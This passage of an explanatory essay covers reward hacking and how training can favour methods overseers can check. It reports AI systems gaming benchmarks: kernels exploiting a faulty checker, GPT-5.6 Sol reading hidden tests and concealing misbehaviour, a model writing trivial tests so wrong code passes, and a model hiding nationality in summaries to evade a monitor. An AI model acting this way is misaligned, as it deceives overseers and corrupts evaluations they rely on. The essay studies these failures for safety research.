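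The original tests also used only one input configuration per task. When Lange and colleagues tried their new kernels on inputs of other sizes, some of the simpler ones lost part of their speed advantage, while a kernel for a more complex image-recognition task kept it. A kernel that is fast for only one size is still a legitimate result and may suit someone who always uses that size, but it isn't the general improvement a reader would expect.

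Later users of Sakana's archive had to do more checking themselves. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct before making any comparison. If the kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and tried the next fastest.

The problem extends beyond Sakana. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, calls reward hacking prevalent in this work and reports that a model may copy the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace. A reviewer looking for strange code would miss this, because the copied code is ordinary human code.

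### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sakana published its figures before noticing how much of the reported speed was false. METR noticed cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but still couldn't produce a reliable figure.

As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR wanted to know how long a task, in human working time, the model could complete half the time. This length is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, not how long it can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a whole day. METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of the form

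$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

METR (2026) defines cheating on these tasks as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one case the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

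| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

A fairly small number of long tasks can produce differences of this size. With an invented b of 0.6, a system with a horizon of 11.3 hours succeeds on 45 per cent of tasks that take a person 16 hours, and a system with a horizon of 270 hours succeeds on 84 per cent. The 270-hour figure, nearly seven working weeks, comes from extending the curve far beyond the longest tasks, so METR has no direct evidence about work that takes a person that long.

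Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. It could also bias the result upwards if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve otherwise. The top of the resulting interval is nearly 900 times the bottom. METR's range for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five.

Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for estimating how often the model will do a task as asked. It may understate the model's ability, though, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Any cheating that METR missed would also count as a success. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

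### Telling cleverness from cheating

Lehman and colleagues define a creative solution, much as Hassabis does, as one that is original and effective. Sakana's false kernels were arguably original and very effective at getting high scores. So the definition helps only once someone has decided what the solution should be effective at. A solution might count as clever if its designer would approve on learning how it works, if it still works when untested conditions change, or if it breaks no rule the solver was given.

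Asking whether the designer would approve gives plausible answers in all three cases. Thompson had wanted evolution to use the physics of the chip freely, and he was pleased with the result. Sakana apologised for its kernels, and METR rejects answers taken from hidden files. But approval depends on the purpose, and a manufacturer who needed the same circuit to work on 10,000 chips would have rejected Thompson's. The designer also has to understand the solution well enough to judge it, and even Thompson could only guess what some of the circuit's cells were doing. Designers who judged by appearance instead might reject a good solution because it looked wrong, as move 37 did at first.

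Changing the test conditions can expose these solutions without anyone having to understand them. A kernel that relies on a fault in the checker fails once someone fixes the checker, and a model that copied a hidden answer from a file has no answer when the file is missing. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* likewise evaluates code on tasks that the agent could not use while improving it. But legitimate solutions can fail such tests too, so someone still has to decide which conditions matter. KataGo lost to the ring attack without having cheated, and every electronic circuit stops working at some temperature.

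A solution can also pass its test under all conditions and still be worthless. AlphaDev's swap move made a real improvement by removing an instruction that was redundant for every input. But suppose a badly designed speed test requires a long calculation and then multiplies the result by zero. A kernel that immediately returns zero is correct for every input and may run 100 times faster, but nobody needed the calculation. Lange and colleagues count removing redundant operations among the ways to cheat such benchmarks. Here the designer's approval is the better criterion, because the kernel does exactly what the task specifies and the fault is in the task.

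Rules are less useful for judging the solution. Thompson's evolutionary search had only a score and no instructions, so it could not have broken a rule. A rule can also exclude something useful. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which discusses the benchmark that Sakana used, counts it as reward hacking when a model calls an existing library instead of writing its own kernel. Calling a library defeats the purpose of a kernel-writing test, but it might satisfy a programmer who only wants a fast calculation.

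Rules matter more when deciding whether to trust the solver with other work. A language model can read an instruction, so if it ignores a clear one to get a better score, it may do the same on a task where nobody is checking closely. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so some of what looks like cheating may come from unclear instructions. But METR also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which is much harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

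## Rewarding results or rewarding methods people can follow

A better test catches a bad solution after a model has produced it. Developers can also influence which solutions a model looks for by choosing what to reward in training.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest approach is to score only the final result, such as whether an answer is right or code passes its tests. A method that no person would use then scores as high as a familiar one if it reaches the same result. AlphaGo's value network learned from results in this way.

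The alternative is to score each step, or the plan behind it, by whether an overseer approves. The overseer can be a person or another AI system. A model trained this way gets no reward for a step whose purpose the overseer cannot see, even if the step would have worked.

### Correct answers that people struggled to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured how rewarding results affects legibility, meaning how easily a person or a weaker system can follow and check a solution. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family, which had already learned from human-written mathematics, on school word problems. The model was rewarded for correct final answers, with a small penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

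The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

The researchers then asked 75 paid contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds per solution. The contractors had no calculator or scratch paper, and nobody told them whether they had judged correctly. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The trial produced 15,983 judgements.

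OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the contractors were slower on solutions from the trained model and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where a reader's check matters most. But 45 seconds is very short, and some contractors may have run out of time on the longer solutions. People with ten minutes might have done much better.

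### Training against a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding solutions that a much weaker model could check. They called the large model that writes solutions the prover. The verifier was a small model, built with about a thousandth of the computing power, that scored how likely a solution was to be correct. Training alternated between the two over several rounds:

1. The verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using problems whose answers the researchers already knew.
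2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, its task was to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it had to write incorrect ones that did so.
3. The new solutions went into the verifier's training data for the next round, so that the same trick would stop working.

The prover wrote a batch of solutions to each problem. If V' is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for the batch, the reward was

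$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The helpful prover's role is to write correct solutions, and the sneaky prover's is to write incorrect ones. The helpful prover gets no reward for a correct solution unless the verifier also rates it more convincing than average.

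The researchers tried another rule that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect the helpful and sneaky roles drifted into different styles of writing. Helpful solutions were mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly incorrect, so the verifier could score well by recognising the style, without learning to find mistakes. Similarly, a human reviewer who rejects odd-looking code could seem accurate if most of the odd code he sees is faulty.

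At first the sneaky prover could convince a verifier with nonsense, such as a rambling essay about why a man might sell lemonade. Its later mistakes were much smaller. In one problem, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. They need 2.875 gallons, so they should buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution is orderly, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and concludes that they should buy four gallons and pay $100 each.

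Meanwhile, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, even though the prover had practised only on convincing a small model and had received no human judgements of its writing.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When it was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that people found hard to follow. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, much as copies of KataGo shared a blind spot.

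### What legibility cost

The prover's solutions became clearer but were less often correct, a loss of accuracy that researchers call the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the method kept half of the improvement that came from training on correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final accuracies of 60 per cent for the legible model and 80 per cent for the model trained on correct answers alone, which means the legible model gave twice as many wrong answers.

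Even someone who checked every answer might not have been safer with the legible model. It was wrong twice as often, but readers made about half as many errors judging its solutions, so roughly the same number of wrong answers would have got past them. This estimate is crude because the readers' errors also include rejecting correct solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues thought their method might exaggerate the loss in accuracy, because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee gave these jobs to separate models. They trained a solver only for correct answers, and a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer.

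On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent. A single model trained with a method close to the older one got 22.3 per cent. Translation therefore nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee ran no human trial to measure how much easier the solutions were to check. They used small, old models, and they note that the older method may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

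A translated solution can also be a sound argument for an answer without showing how the solver found it. This is harmless in a school problem, because a correct argument establishes the answer whoever found it. With software, the reader needs to check the program that will run, so people have to use the translated version itself, as with the C++ version of AlphaDev's routines.

### Approval one step at a time

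The prover-verifier game makes solutions easier to follow, but it still rewards complete solutions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to limit the strategies a model learns. It addresses tasks in which a model acts several times and can use an early action to make a later one score better than it should.

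In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model in situation $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here r is the reward for a single action, T is the last step and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over what might happen next. Under MONA, the model maximises

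$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

Suppose an odd first step earns no reward itself but leads to a reward of 1 at the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, ordinary training credits the first step with 0.9, whether or not anyone understands why it worked. MONA credits it with the overseer's estimate of its value, which may be zero. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

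Scoring each step is not enough to achieve this. If training still adds up the rewards over the whole task, a model can gain from steps that look good individually but set up a trick.

### The test-driven programming task

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. For each programming problem, the model wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character.

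Gemini could already solve such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this may have subtly affected learning. Both training methods used the same scores. The only difference was that under ordinary training, the reward for the code also influenced how the model learned to write tests.

One problem asked for a program that sorts a list. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code was `return A`, which returns the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote `return sorted(A)`.

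The scores explain the ordinary model's choice. Ten copies of a correct test scored as well as ten different tests, so the model lost no points at the first step by repeating one. With those tests, the wrong program passed every time, and its length penalty was 0.016 lower because it was eight characters shorter than the right one. Later in training, the ordinary model often just returned a fixed value.

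Across ten training runs with each method, the ordinary model earned higher rewards in training but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. MONA prevented the model from learning to write easy tests for its own code, even though the overseer would have given full marks to ten copies of one test. Easy tests brought the model no extra reward, because the later reward for the code did not count towards the choice of tests, though MONA did not particularly reward thorough tests either.

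A person reading these tests would have spotted the trick immediately. The experiment is a simple stand-in for cases where nobody would spot it, so it shows that MONA can remove the incentive for a known trick, but not how well it would work on a large software project. MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing code that recognises each test's input and returns the expected answer.

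### Where the approval comes from

In a second task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided from its summary whether to accept. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one -1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4.

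A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The ordinary model still exceeded 0.4 by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants. The data had been rigged so that rejecting these applicants counted as correct. The MONA model stayed at about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality hardly affected its decisions.

The researchers then based the approval on results by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model, letting it make the loan decision, and using the outcome as the score. The model being trained again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. MONA therefore needs an overseer who judges whether a plan seems good without seeing how it turns out. This is a problem for the view that results are the best evidence about an unfamiliar method.

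Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways an overseer could decide whether to approve a model's step. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the model continues, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases. The overseer could also ask a research team or a prediction market. In general, the more the approval depends on actual outcomes, the higher the reward a model can reach and the weaker the protection.

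Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing perfect approval with approval that a program had learned from examples. Camera Dropbox is a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but it can block the camera and push in two. In the original project's data, agents given ordinary training blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes in 91.5 per cent of cases, while those trained using MONA with perfect approval behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

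With learned approval, the best run never used the trick but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most of his settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Good strategies that an overseer would reject

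Farquhar and colleagues concede that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the move showed foresight that surprised people. A model that learns only what its overseer understands will miss excellent strategies along with harmful ones. For this reason, in January 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, whose reward hacking they thought developers could probably still detect and correct. METR later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which makes that assumption less safe.

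Recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of it, which loosens the limit. The researchers prove that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each step, a model that optimises it perfectly will do at least as well as the expert. But experts' ability to recognise good steps would probably not have helped with move 37, which professionals mistook for an error. Professionals today might approve more moves of that kind, partly because they have trained with programs that were not restricted to approved moves.

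One can state the trade-off roughly in numbers. Let g be the gain from a good unfamiliar strategy, compared with the best one an overseer would approve, and h the harm from a bad one that fools the checker. Let p be the share of good strategies among the unfamiliar ones that training on results selects. Unrestricted training is then better on average if

$$p > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

If the harm equals the gain, just over half of the strategies need to be good. If the harm is 20 times the gain, more than 95 per cent do.

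A lost game of Go does little harm, and the rules decide who won, so training on results makes sense there. For a system that runs a company's payments, h could be enormous. p is also hard to estimate, since a checker fooled by a bad strategy will count it as good. Estimating p therefore requires examining a sample of the selected strategies in another way, such as with tests the model couldn't access in training.

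Overseers can be fooled too. Under MONA, a model still gains by making a single step look better than it is. The sneaky prover's solution to the paint problem is easy to follow, but one division in it is wrong.
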